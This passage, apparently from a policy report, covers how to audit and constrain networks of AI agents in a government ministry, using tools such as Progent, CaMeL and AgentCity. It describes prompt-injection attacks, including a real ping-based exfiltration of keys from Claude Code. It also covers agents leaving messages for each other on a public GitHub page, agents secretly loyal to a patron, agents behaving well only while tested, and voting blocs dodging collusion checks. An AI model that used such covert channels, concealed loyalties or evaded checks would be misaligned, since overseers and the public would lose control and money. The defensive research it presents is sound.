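| 1 | None | Official to orchestrator | Arrange cleaning for the regional offices | Official's signed order, up to €500,000 | Accepted |
| 2 | Entry 1 | Orchestrator to drafting agent | Write a contract | The order in entry 1 | Contract C-118 submitted |
| 3 | Entry 2 | Orchestrator to approving agent | Check C-118 | Ministry's spending rules | Approved, with a code |
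| 4 | Entry 3 | Orchestrator to paying agent | Pay for C-118 | The code in entry 3 | Payment 4471 sent |

The auditor works backwards from the payment. The bank's record of the amount and the recipient matches entry 4. The payment used the code that the approving agent issued for contract C-118. The contract follows from the official's order, the signature on the order is genuine and the price is below the limit. So the official caused the payment, acting within a €500,000 authority. If the official says that the minister insisted on this supplier, people have to carry out the rest of the inquiry.

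Now suppose that one of the minister's advisers gave the orchestrator its instructions through a channel that the log doesn't cover. The log has no entry 1, so entry 2 has no recorded origin. The contract, the approval and the payment all look correct. The auditor can show that every agent did its part but can't find out who wanted the payment. The auditor also can't show that anyone broke the rule that each payment must begin with an authorised official's order, because there might have been an order that wasn't recorded. If the adviser had used the official's login instead, the log would have looked complete and pointed to the wrong person.

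Existing tools are weakest at this end of the chain. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis records which agent carried out an action but not the full series of requests behind it. AP2 does not currently cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the orchestrator's operator responsible for keeping the trail coherent across agents and organisations, but here the operator is the ministry, which may have the most to hide.

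Nian and colleagues describe a method that can preserve some evidence when a log is lost. It hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test, with all the agents' identifiers removed, it attributed only 21.5% to 24.5% to the right agent. Even a perfect version of the method would show which agent wrote the contract but not who asked for it.

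A better remedy is to make gaps in the record a problem for someone other than the auditor. If the bank refused every payment that arrived without a complete chain of signed requests, the adviser could not get the money without leaving a trace.

### What records can miss

The 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face case came from a single intrusion. A government's agents could produce far more every day, and more detailed logs take more money and expertise to analyse. Software can check every entry against a formal rule, but people will read only a small sample of them. Someone who knows how auditors choose their sample can keep a false contract out of it, for instance by splitting the contract into several smaller ones, each below the amount that attracts auditors' attention.

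Agents can also communicate through channels that nobody thought to monitor. Steptoe describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents in separate runs used a public page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a message board and left instructions there for later agents. A log of direct messages between agents would not have included these exchanges. To catch them, investigators would have to record what agents write to outside services and notice that other agents read it.

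An agent's reasons are harder to establish than its actions. The Singapore Consensus recommends logging an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and the information that influenced it. This log can be very useful when an agent has made an honest mistake. But the agent under investigation produces the reasoning, and nothing guarantees that it includes the considerations that determined the agent's decision. If an agent responsible for approvals were secretly loyal to a patron, it could explain every favour to the patron's companies as good value for money.

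An auditor can test an agent's stated reason by repeating the decision with one detail changed. Suppose the approving agent says that it chose a supplier on price. The auditor runs the same agent on a hundred copies of the contract with the supplier's name and a hundred with a different name. If it approves 90 of one set and 40 of the other, the name affected its decisions, even though it cited price. The test works only if the ministry has kept the exact model, its instructions and everything it read at the time, and if the auditor suspects the right supplier. A capable agent might also recognise the test and behave well until it is over.

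### The tools available in 2026

Most commercial agents give outsiders few ways to see or question what they are doing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. Ten provided detailed records of their actions along with visible reasoning. Seven published stable identifiers that websites could verify, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests so that websites could confirm where they came from. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent told users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. The researchers did not test the products, so some may have had undocumented features.

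Standards for identifying agents are developing quickly. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* presents an open system that connects an agent to an internet domain name, a certificate and a public log of registrations. The system establishes who an agent is but leaves others to decide what the agent may do, and its specifications are still drafts. In November, with the support of 11 organisations, the project joined the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source software.

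Google has contributed its payments protocol, AP2, to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards. Google and Mastercard have also contributed Verifiable Intent, a format for proving what a user authorised. According to Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, banks and sellers can check this proof without relying on a company's private logs, and each sees only the part it needs. Beyond payments, the IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft internet standard, specifies verifiable records of agents' conversations for later audits.

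Governments are at an earlier stage in identifying agents. In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, was still asking how organisations might identify agents and what information an identity should include (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). In August Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said that the government did not yet have a unified system for identifying agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Without one, an auditor tracing a payment between two agencies' networks could lose the trail at the boundary.

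## How can what agents do, know and share be limited?

Auditors usually find a false contract after the money has been paid. To prevent the payment, engineers have to limit the agents beforehand. They can limit what each agent does by controlling its permissions and spending, and what it knows and shares by controlling where information goes.

### Permissions that fit the task

Least privilege is an old rule of computer security that each part of a system gets only the permissions it needs for its task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, applies the rule to AI agents. The researchers treat the model inside an agent as untrusted, much as an operating system treats a newly downloaded app.

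The rule is harder to apply to agents than to apps. An app does a fixed job, so its developer can list its permissions once. The permissions an agent needs change with each request, since a user may ask it to book a flight and later to pay a bill.

One answer is to start every agent with no access. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a trusted authority then issue narrow permissions for each task. Each permission would name the destination, the kind of data and the purpose, and agents could not forge it. An agent that hands work to another may also need to pass on a permission, and it should be able to pass on only part of its own. If the ministry's approving agent can approve cleaning contracts up to €500,000, it could let a helper approve cleaning contracts up to €50,000, but it could not let the helper approve vehicle contracts.

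An agent can also misuse another agent's permissions by asking it to do something the first agent isn't allowed to do. Computer scientists call this the **confused deputy** problem. For example, the drafting agent can't send money, but it can tell the paying agent that the minister's office needs a payment today. If the paying agent relies on its own general permission to make payments, it will send the money without checking whether the drafting agent had the authority to request it. The remedy is for the paying agent to act only on authority that comes with the request, such as the approving agent's code.

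### Budgets, expiry and revocation

A limit on each payment is easy to evade by splitting a large payment into small ones. A budget works better if the software keeps a running total across all payments and all copies of the agent.

Limits on attempts and computing time make it harder to get a false contract approved by submitting many versions of it. Suppose the approving agent wrongly passes one false contract in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent. Someone who can submit three versions has about a 0.3% chance of getting one through. With a thousand versions, the chance is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). An AI agent can write a thousand versions in an afternoon, so a check that would stop a human fraudster may not stop an agent with unlimited attempts and computing time.

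Permissions should also expire when the task ends, so that a forgotten agent doesn't keep access to the bank. Revocation, which means cancelling a permission early, works only if the software checks the current list of permissions before every action. Whoever controls that list can stop lawful payments as well as thefts.

### Checking each action before it runs

A gateway is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each action before it runs. The main requirement is that every request must go through the check, which security researchers call complete mediation. This is hard to achieve in practice. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

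For the ministry's payments, the gateway might enforce these permissions:

| Agent | Actions it may take | What it may read | Whom it may write to | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting agent | Submit a contract | Suppliers' offers, the budget | Suppliers, the approving agent | Three drafts for each contract |
| Approving agent | Approve or reject a contract, issue a payment code | Submitted contracts, the spending rules | The drafting and paying agents | €500,000 for each contract |
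| Paying agent | Send one transfer for each code | Approved contracts, bank details | The bank | €2 million a day |
| Record-keeping agent | Add entries, but not change or delete them | Contracts, approvals, payments | The audit office | Permission renewed monthly |
| Orchestrator | Assign tasks | The progress of each task | The four agents, by task number only | 200 tasks a day |

Suppose a supplier's offer contains a hidden sentence telling the reader to send €90,000 to a certain account at once. This is a **prompt injection**, text planted in data so that an agent will mistake it for an instruction.

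1. The drafting agent reads the offer, takes the sentence for an order and requests a transfer.
2. The gateway looks for a rule that lets the drafting agent make transfers. It finds none, so it blocks the request and returns an error.
3. The drafting agent tries to ask the paying agent instead. The gateway blocks this message too, because the drafting agent may write only to suppliers and the approving agent.
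4. If the message had somehow got through, the paying agent would have had no code to give the bank, and the bank would have refused the transfer.

These limits restrict a secretly loyal agent as well as a tricked one, as long as the person it serves can't change the gateway. They are much less effective against the minister, whose administrator can add a line to the table.

### A worked example: Progent

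Each new task needs its own rules, and officials can't write them by hand thousands of times a day. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules, and ordinary software limits what the model can change.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice, titled "TODOs for the week", asks for. Progent handles the task like this:

1. The language model writes the first rules from the user's request alone. They allow one action, a search for that email. Progent blocks everything that no rule allows.
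2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding permission to read email, look up Slack details and post to Slack. Because this expands the agent's permissions, someone has to approve it.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model proposes allowing posts only to that name. This narrows the permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
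4. One of the recent emails contains a prompt injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to an outside address. If this fools the model into proposing a new permission to send email, Progent recognises an expansion and asks for approval again. Without approval, it blocks the email.
5. The agent posts the summary and finishes the task.

Progent doesn't ask a language model whether a change is an expansion. If A(P) is the set of all actions that the rules P allow, new rules P′ are a narrowing when

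A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that everything the new rules allow was already allowed. A program called an SMT solver can check this for every possible amount, recipient and message at once. Between approvals, the set of permitted actions can therefore only shrink or stay the same, even if an attacker controls the model that writes the rules.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. The agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

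| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First rules only, with no changes | 2.5% |
| Changes allowed, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

The agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks as before. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have few decisions to make. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved a malicious tool whose name and description closely resembled a legitimate tool's.

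The researchers also tested Progent on a network with a coordinator and six specialists, including a banking agent. They put one set of rules around the whole network instead of one around each agent, because all the agents worked for the same user. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Newer models resist these attacks better on their own, but Progent still helped. It cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%.

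The mathematical guarantee covers changes to the rules but doesn't ensure that the rules are good. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's protection depends heavily on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the agent's permissions, such as a supplier persuading the drafting agent to prefer its offer over an equally valid one.

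Progent is designed for a user who means well. If the minister asks the network to pay a friend's company, the language model will write rules that allow exactly that payment. But Progent also accepts general rules, ranked in layers of priority, that no task can override. A ban on payments to ministers' relatives could go in the top layer, where it would bind the minister as long as someone else controlled that layer.

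### Ceilings on agency

Permissions limit what an agent can do in a particular network. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose that regulators also limit how much agency a system may have in the first place. They define agency by three properties, which they distinguish from intelligence:

- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences from one task to another.
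- **Independent operation** is how far it proceeds without asking people for guidance.
- **Goal persistence** is how long it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail.

To measure these properties, they would train simple detectors on the numbers a model computes internally as it works. They would then use "agency sliders" to turn each property up or down. If h is the model's internal state at some stage of its calculation and v is the direction in which, say, goal persistence increases, the slider replaces h with

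h + αv

where α sets the size and direction of the change. Other researchers have used this method to adjust a model's picture of its user's age and education.

With such measurements, regulators could require tests before release and set stricter limits on agency in sensitive fields. Insurers could charge more for systems with more agency. The law would forbid developing or deploying systems above a hard ceiling, as it might forbid car engines that exceed an emissions limit. Boddy and Joseph report no experiments of their own and say that the approach still needs empirical validation.

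Boddy and Joseph are mainly concerned with agents that escape human control, and a ceiling might well help with that. It does less to limit the people who direct agents, since a minister could run a thousand agents that are each below the ceiling. It could even make matters worse, because Boddy and Joseph suggest low preference rigidity for agents that should stay responsive to their users, and an agent that readily adapts to its user may also be easier to talk out of refusing an unlawful order.

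### Where information may go

Permissions determine whether an agent can read a file and whether it can send an email, but not whether it can put the file in the email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if an agent can send email at all, an attacker can get it to send sensitive data in a plausible message. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks on agents. In all eleven, information went where it should not have, but only about half involved excessive permissions.

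One of these attacks was on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An attacker hid an instruction in a code file, telling the agent to read secret keys stored on the programmer's computer and then run "ping", a harmless command that checks whether another computer is reachable. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running ping. Ping finds the other computer by looking up its name. The attacker had the agent put the secret keys in that name, so the lookup delivered them to the attacker.

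The attack needed private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, so removing any one of them would have stopped it. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta", a term Hyland and colleagues use in warning against giving one agent all three. But useful agents often need all three. The ministry's drafting agent reads confidential offers, which come from outsiders, and has to write back to suppliers.

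Information-flow control offers another way to make such an agent safer. Engineers label data and enforce rules about where data with each label may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a simple version with two levels of secrecy and two levels of trust:

| Data in the ministry | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published spending rules | Public | Trusted |
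| Suppliers' registered bank details | Secret | Trusted |
| A supplier's website | Public | Untrusted |
| A sealed offer | Secret | Untrusted |

When an agent combines data, the result takes the strictest label of each kind. A note based on the bank details and the website is both secret and untrusted. Two rules cover most cases. An agent may take an important action, such as making a payment, based only on trusted data. It may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

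Two levels of secrecy are too crude for rival suppliers, who may each read their own offer but not the other's. Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list everyone who may read the data. When an agent combines two documents, only people on both lists may read the result. Suppose Alba and Brio, two cleaning companies, bid for the same contract:

| Document | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Alba's offer | The ministry, Alba |
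| Brio's offer | The ministry, Brio |
| A comparison of the two | The ministry |

Alba has hidden a line in its offer asking for the lowest competing price. The drafting agent compares the offers, follows the hidden instruction and writes a letter telling Alba Brio's price. The permission table lets the agent write to suppliers, so an ordinary permission check would allow the letter. The gateway also checks the label, which doesn't allow Alba to read anything based on Brio's offer, so it blocks the letter.

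This rule limits insiders as well as outsiders. If an official wanted a friend's company to win the contract and told the drafting agent to leak Brio's price, the gateway would block that letter too.

### Separating planning from reading

Once the drafting agent has seen Brio's offer, the rule would block any letter it wrote to Alba, even one that only thanked Alba for its offer. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a language model's input influenced a given sentence, so the software assumes that everything the agent has read influenced everything it writes.

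Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, measured how much this costs. They counted the tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed on AgentDojo when nobody was attacking them:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no flow rules | Ordinary agent with flow rules | FIDES with flow rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
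| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Flow rules stopped every attack that broke them. Without the rules, the ordinary agent fell for 152 attacks.

FIDES, the system in the last column, recovers some of the lost work by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. It stores the text under a name, such as "offer 1", which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading the text. If the plan depends on what the offer says, a separate model with no tools can read it. FIDES can restrict that model's answer to yes or no, so an attacker can hardly use the answer to give the planning model instructions.

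CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind designed in 2025, separates the two jobs more strictly. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, one model reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short computer program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted documents. Ordinary software runs the program, calls the tools and labels every value with its source and who may read it.

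Suppose an official asks for a contract with the cheapest supplier that meets the specification. The planning model writes a program that extracts the price and account number from each offer, picks the lowest price and submits a contract. An instruction hidden in an offer can't add a payment to the program, because the planning model never reads the offer.

Alba's hidden text can still affect the facts, for example by making the second model report a false price or a different account number. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that this kind of separation protects the order of actions but not the data inside them. The labels help here, because the ministry can forbid payments to any account number that came from an offer and not from its own register.

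Labels on data can miss an outsider's influence over which steps the program takes. If the program sends urgent contracts to a faster approval process, a supplier can choose that process by writing "urgent", even though every value in the final contract comes from a trusted source. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that labels that follow data but ignore such choices don't make every plan safe. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to cover these choices.

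This protection makes agents much less able to complete some kinds of work. *ATrust* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL on AgentDojo with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model. Without a defence, 10.8% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 61.5% of its tasks while under attack. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded in banking, messaging or office work, and 0.7% did in travel, but the agent completed only 37.0% of its tasks. Completion fell from 64.6% to 55.6% in banking and from 50.7% to 5.0% in travel. Work in a payments office follows fixed procedures, so it is probably closer to the banking tasks.

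Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to flow control because the protected agent has to finish without human help, while the unprotected agent takes actions that a careful company would make a person approve. They built an agent that takes the flow rules into account when it plans. On AgentDojo it needed up to 1.9 times fewer human approvals than FIDES. If an email lists ten jobs, for example, the agent can ask the user once whether to trust the email, instead of asking for approval ten times.

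Fewer approvals help a busy user, but they also give people fewer chances to refuse actions that could concentrate power.

A written plan also gives inspectors something to check before anything happens. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, turns a CaMeL plan into a map of every path the program could take and checks it against rules about the order of events. In the ministry, one rule might be

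Always(paid ⇒ approved)

which means that at no point on any path has the network paid for a contract that it hasn't approved. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT shows the path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. CaMeL by itself checks each action only when the program reaches it, so it would discover the missing approval at the last step.

### Labels that spread

In a network, labels pass from agent to agent along with the data, and under the simple rules they can only get stricter. Researchers call this **label creep**. After a few weeks, nearly everything in the ministry could be labelled secret and untrusted, and the agents could do very little with it.

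In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how the layout of a network affects the problem. They used thousands of artificial tasks made up of linked steps, some of which introduced sensitive data. The simulation did not involve language models. They counted the steps that created or touched sensitive labels and compared each layout with an ideal one, in which agents that needed each other's results could communicate directly.

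A star, in which everything passes through an orchestrator, did worst. With five working agents and four sensitive steps out of twenty, it left about 5 percentage points more of the steps affected than the ideal layout did, compared with about 3 points for a ring and almost zero when every agent could contact every other. The orchestrator in a star sees everything it passes on and so picks up all the labels, which is another reason to let it handle task numbers instead of contracts.

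Direct links also create work, because someone has to monitor them. Connecting every pair among n agents takes n(n − 1)/2 links, so five agents need 10 and twenty need 190. Gregory and colleagues found that spreading a task over more agents reduced label creep but increased the number of links. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents also reduced label creep, but it concentrates the most sensitive permissions in those agents, which is awkward if the aim is to divide power.

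Even the ideal layout did not eliminate label creep, so networks also need a safe way to relax labels, known as declassification. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a permission to release data that works only once, for one sender, one recipient and one exact message. The permission doesn't control what the recipient does afterwards. *SafeFlow* (2026) lets a language model point out evidence for a release but not authorise it. Its more detailed version also puts special controls on money transfers and changes to access rights. Controlling changes to access rights is particularly useful in the ministry, because a fraudster who can't make a payment may try to get the right to make one.

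Whoever can declassify information decides what others may learn. A minister with that right could release a rival's tax records and keep the ministry's own contracts secret without breaking any rule on information flow.

### Enforcement in the network itself

Engineers can build these checks into each agent's software, but then every developer has to build them properly. Tran and colleagues propose moving them into the network. Each agent gets a "sidecar", a separate program that intercepts everything the agent sends to other agents, tools or outside services. A central control system, which the agents can't reach, supplies the rules.

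The sidecar applies fixed rules to simple cases, such as whether the paying agent may contact the bank. It sends harder cases to a model that evaluates the context. For example, medical details may be appropriate in a message to a health service but not in one to a restaurant, even if the agent has permission to contact both. The sidecar can then allow the message, remove part of it, block it or refer it to a person.

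Because the sidecar sits outside the agent, it works even if the ministry can't inspect the model it rents. This gives the ministry some protection against the platform company. If an agent secretly loyal to the company tried to send it contracts, the sidecar could block the message, as long as the company didn't also run the sidecar.

Tran and colleagues offer this as a design for further research. An attacker could use false context to mislead the model that judges the harder cases. Checking what agents receive is harder than checking what they send, because a hostile sender can hide or fake the information that the check needs. The sidecar also can't control data that has left the organisation. Every sidecar takes its rules from one control system, which makes that system one of the most powerful parts of the network.

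### When each agent sees only a fragment

Limits on what agents know protect the public from ordinary crimes such as fraud. If the drafting agent never sees bank details, a fraudster who tricks it can't get them from it. But the same limits can also protect a minister who abuses the network, because agents that can't see the abuse can't object to it.

Suppose the minister wants to punish newspapers critical of the government by stopping their public grants. An official gives the network a file and asks it to suspend payments to every organisation listed in it. In a network built like CaMeL, the planning model writes a program that extracts the account numbers and suspends payments to each one, but it never receives the names. The reading model receives the names, but it is asked only to extract the account numbers and isn't told what they are for. The paying agent receives forty account numbers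 and an instruction to suspend payments to them. A single well-trained agent given the whole file might have noticed that every organisation was a newspaper critical of the government, and refused.

Engineers can't easily fix this by letting the planning model see more, because the text that would reveal the abuse arrives through the same channel as prompt injections and can look much the same. A note in the file saying "these suspensions are illegal, stop at once" could come from an honest official or a fraudster.

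People in a government office can get around such compartments. A cashier who notices forty strange suspensions can ask a colleague about them over lunch. Agents can communicate only through the channels their designers give them, and flow rules may forbid the paying agent from discussing secret account numbers with anyone. Training agents to refuse unlawful orders is then a much weaker safeguard, because the evidence that would make them refuse is spread across several agents that can't share it.

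But removing the compartments would help other wrongdoers. An agent that makes payments and is secretly loyal to a supplier has trouble favouring that supplier if it sees only codes and account numbers. Agents can also conspire more easily if they share everything. The ministry therefore needs ways to reveal when separate tasks add up to something illegitimate, without giving every agent all the data.

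Officials could sign a statement of each task's purpose, and every agent involved would receive it. An agent asked to suspend newspapers' grants for "correction of duplicate payments" could compare that purpose with its own part of the task and report a mismatch. Officials can lie about the purpose, but the signed statement would give investigators evidence of the lie.

The ministry could also add a reviewing agent that sees the whole task, including the names, but can only pause it and alert the audit office. Hyland and colleagues recommend separating knowledge from authority to stop agents from doing harm, and here the same separation would let an agent notice harm safely. A prompt injection might fool the reviewer but could not make it send money. The reviewer would still see a great deal about the ministry's work and the people it pays, so its operator would have a powerful surveillance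 tool.

Finally, the labels themselves can keep a route open to the auditors. When agents combine data, only readers on every list remain. If the audit office is on every list, it stays on the list of everything the agents produce:

{ministry, Alba, audit office} ∩ {ministry, Brio, audit office} = {ministry, audit office}

No flow rule would then stop an agent from reporting its suspicions to the audit office. But a single list that omits the audit office is enough to block such a report. If the minister can label the file of newspapers "ministry only", the auditors lose the right to see the file, the suspensions and every message based on them.

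## Can powers be divided among agents as in a constitution?

A minister who can label a file "ministry only" can make a rule, apply it and decide who may object to it. Most constitutions divide those powers among a legislature, an executive and courts. Several researchers propose dividing the work of AI agents similarly, so that the agents that make the rules don't also carry them out or judge the results.

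### One agent that plans, acts and judges

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) calls it a "logic monopoly" when one agent plans its work, carries it out and evaluates the result. In the ministry, such an agent might decide that a repair was too urgent to wait for competing offers, hire a company and then report that the repair had gone well. If it was wrong about the urgency, it would probably not notice when it reviewed its own work.

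Popular tools for building agent networks let developers make one agent a planner and another a reviewer. But these roles usually exist only in the agents' written instructions, so an agent that an attacker has tricked can act outside its role. Ruan wants the surrounding system to enforce the roles, and blames the lack of enforcement for six kinds of failure, from security holes to runaway costs. That may be too much to attribute to one cause. In one of Ruan's examples, agents kept a conversation going for nine days, and a cap on computing time would have ended it without a separate judge.

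*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) uses the same term for a different problem, in which the monopoly belongs to a whole population of agents with many owners, which plans, acts and evaluates while no person can see how. Giving each agent a separate reviewer might end the monopoly in the earlier sense, but people still could not follow what the population was doing. Neither definition covers a minister who owns all the agents and can see everything they do.

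### How AgentCity divides power

In AgentCity, agents make the rules, ordinary software carries them out and people settle disputes. The rules are written as smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, because people can read a program but can't reliably follow an agent's reasoning. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep so that no single party can secretly alter it.

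Suppose several ministries and their suppliers join such a network, and one ministry's agent proposes a contract to clean forty offices.

1. At least five agents must sponsor the proposal.
2. The agents receive data on past performance, take a trial vote and debate for up to three rounds.
3. Each agent has one vote and ranks all the competing proposals. At least 60% of the agents must take part. The proposal that wins the most head-to-head comparisons succeeds.
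4. Software checks the winning proposal against the constitution, including its budget limits and the separation of the branches.
5. An agent called the Codifier turns the proposal into a smart contract by filling in a template. Software then checks that the two match.
6. Suppliers' agents bid for the work, and the one with the best score gets it.
7. The supplier's agent does the work and, to guard against tampering, submits a hash of its records before anyone evaluates the result.
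8. Software checks the agent's behaviour and its results. It freezes suspicious work until people have looked at it.

Each branch has different information and powers:

| Branch | Who acts | What it sees | What it can't see or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-making | Agents | Data on performance | See the internal state of work in progress, or carry out its own rules |
| Execution | Software and the agents that win tasks | The terms of the contract | See the debate behind the contract, or change its terms |
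| Judgement | People | The audit trail and the voting record | Start new tasks, or command the other branches |

The smart contracts enforce this division by accepting each kind of request only from the branch with the power to make it. For example, a rule-making agent that tried to release a payment would get an error.

Hiding the debate from the agents that do the work makes it harder for one branch to influence another. It also keeps those agents from seeing the purpose of a decision, as with the newspapers' grants, although the people judging disputes could still see who voted for the decision.

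The contracts have three levels, and people write the top two. The top level contains the constitution and the register of agents and their owners, and no agent can change it. The middle level sets the procedures for each branch. Agents write only the bottom level, which covers the budgets, deadlines and quality standards for particular tasks.

Only people can set the numbers that govern the agents themselves. These include the minimum deposit, the share of agents that must vote, the speed at which reputations change, the threshold for freezing an agent and the weights for scoring bids. With the default weights, a bid's score is

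0.6 × reputation × fit + 0.4 × (1 − price ÷ budget)

where fit measures how well the agent's abilities match the task. Suppose Alba and Brio both fit the cleaning job perfectly (a fit of 1), and the budget is €500,000:

| Supplier | Reputation | Price | Score with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | Score with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alba | 0.9 | €450,000 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Brio | 0.6 | €350,000 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

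Alba wins with the default weights and Brio wins with the others. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide who gets the contract without changing either bid.

Every agent has a registered human owner, who also owns any agents it creates. Disputes go to a group of people called the Override Panel, which can freeze or unfreeze agents, take an owner's deposit and amend the constitution. The panel needs at least five members, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven. Members can't judge cases that involve their own agents, and a two-thirds majority can penalise a member who misbehaves.

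AgentCity also provides four "clerk" agents, which register members, run debates, supply evidence and write the contracts. They can't vote, but an agent that chooses the evidence can influence the vote. Ruan and Zhang assume that the clerks are honest and leave the danger of a compromised clerk for later research. This is a serious gap if the platform company supplies all four.

### An experiment without results

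Ruan and Zhang published the design while their experiments were still running, so they had no results to report. They had completed only a small trial with five agents and mock contracts, which showed that the experiment was feasible.

The main experiment is a simulation in which 200 agents share a pool of resources and work on joint projects. It compares four arrangements: no rules, rules in the agents' instructions, rules enforced by contracts, and the full system with financial incentives and human judges. Halfway through the simulation, 15 hostile agents join, five of which vote as a bloc. Ruan and Zhang predict that agents will complete more than 80% of projects under the full system and fewer than 40% without rules.

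Success would show that the system can keep agents productive, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether the system limits power. The experiment doesn't include an owner who deliberately misuses agents. It also uses a program with fixed rules in place of the human judges, so nobody can pressure or replace them.

The bloc is also unusually easy to catch because its five members submit identical rankings, and the software looks for rankings that are too similar. Even so, this method works well only with a long ballot. There are 120 ways to rank five proposals, so if 200 independent agents ranked them at random, about 166 of the 19,900 pairs would match by chance. With twenty proposals, chance matches would almost disappear. But a more careful bloc could agree only on its first choice and vary the rest, a tactic that Ruan and Zhang plan to study separately.

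### How hard should each rule be to change?

A constitution protects some rules by making them harder to change than ordinary laws. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) asks which rules deserve that protection when agents manage buildings. The paper sets out a research agenda and illustrates it with an invented example.

On a summer day, the electricity grid's agent asks an office building to use 120 kilowatts less between 2 and 4 p.m. The building's agent offers to let the rooms get warmer. The normal limit is 26 degrees, and the tenants' agent can agree to raise it to 27 in return for payment. None of these agents can raise a separate ceiling of 28 degrees, which protects occupants who have no part in the deal, including people especially vulnerable to heat. Changing that ceiling requires notice, the consent of every group involved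 and human approval.

A program between the agents and the cooling system checks the plan against a 28-degree ceiling. It predicts a peak of 27.5 degrees, with a margin of error of 1.2 degrees, and blocks the plan because the temperature could reach 28.7 degrees. The building's agent then proposes cooling the rooms in advance, which lowers the predicted peak to 26.7 degrees. The program allows this plan because the peak is 27.9 degrees even with the margin added. It adds the margin only when it checks the 28-degree ceiling. The parties to the deal can charge for the risk of exceeding the normal limit, but the occupants can't.

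Ghoroghi's test for when to protect a rule adapts an idea from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. It compares two worst cases: the harm to others, especially absent or future people, if those present can easily change the rule, and the harm from delay and rigidity if they can't. A rule deserves protection when the first harm is greater.

The ministry could sort its rules this way:

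| Rule | Worst case if it is easy to change | Worst case if it is hard to change | Suitable procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a cleaning contract | Offices stay dirty for a week | Small changes take months | The agents involved agree |
| No payments to ministers' relatives | A minister and a relative split public money | A relative's honest company loses a contract | Parliament and the audit office agree |
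| Daily spending limit | A minister empties the budget | Flood victims wait for help | Parliament and the audit office agree, with a short emergency exception |

The spending limit is the hardest of these because both worst cases are severe. A minister who wants to remove it will say that delay could kill people, and sometimes that will be true. The test doesn't specify who should estimate the harms. Ghoroghi leaves open who should choose the protected limits and who should oversee the enforcing program, which itself holds real power.

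AgentCity separates rules that agents can change from rules that only people can change. Ghoroghi's test would also distinguish among the rules that people set. For example, the panel might be free to adjust the weights for bids but need much wider consent to change its own membership rules.

### Do the branches have reasons to check each other?

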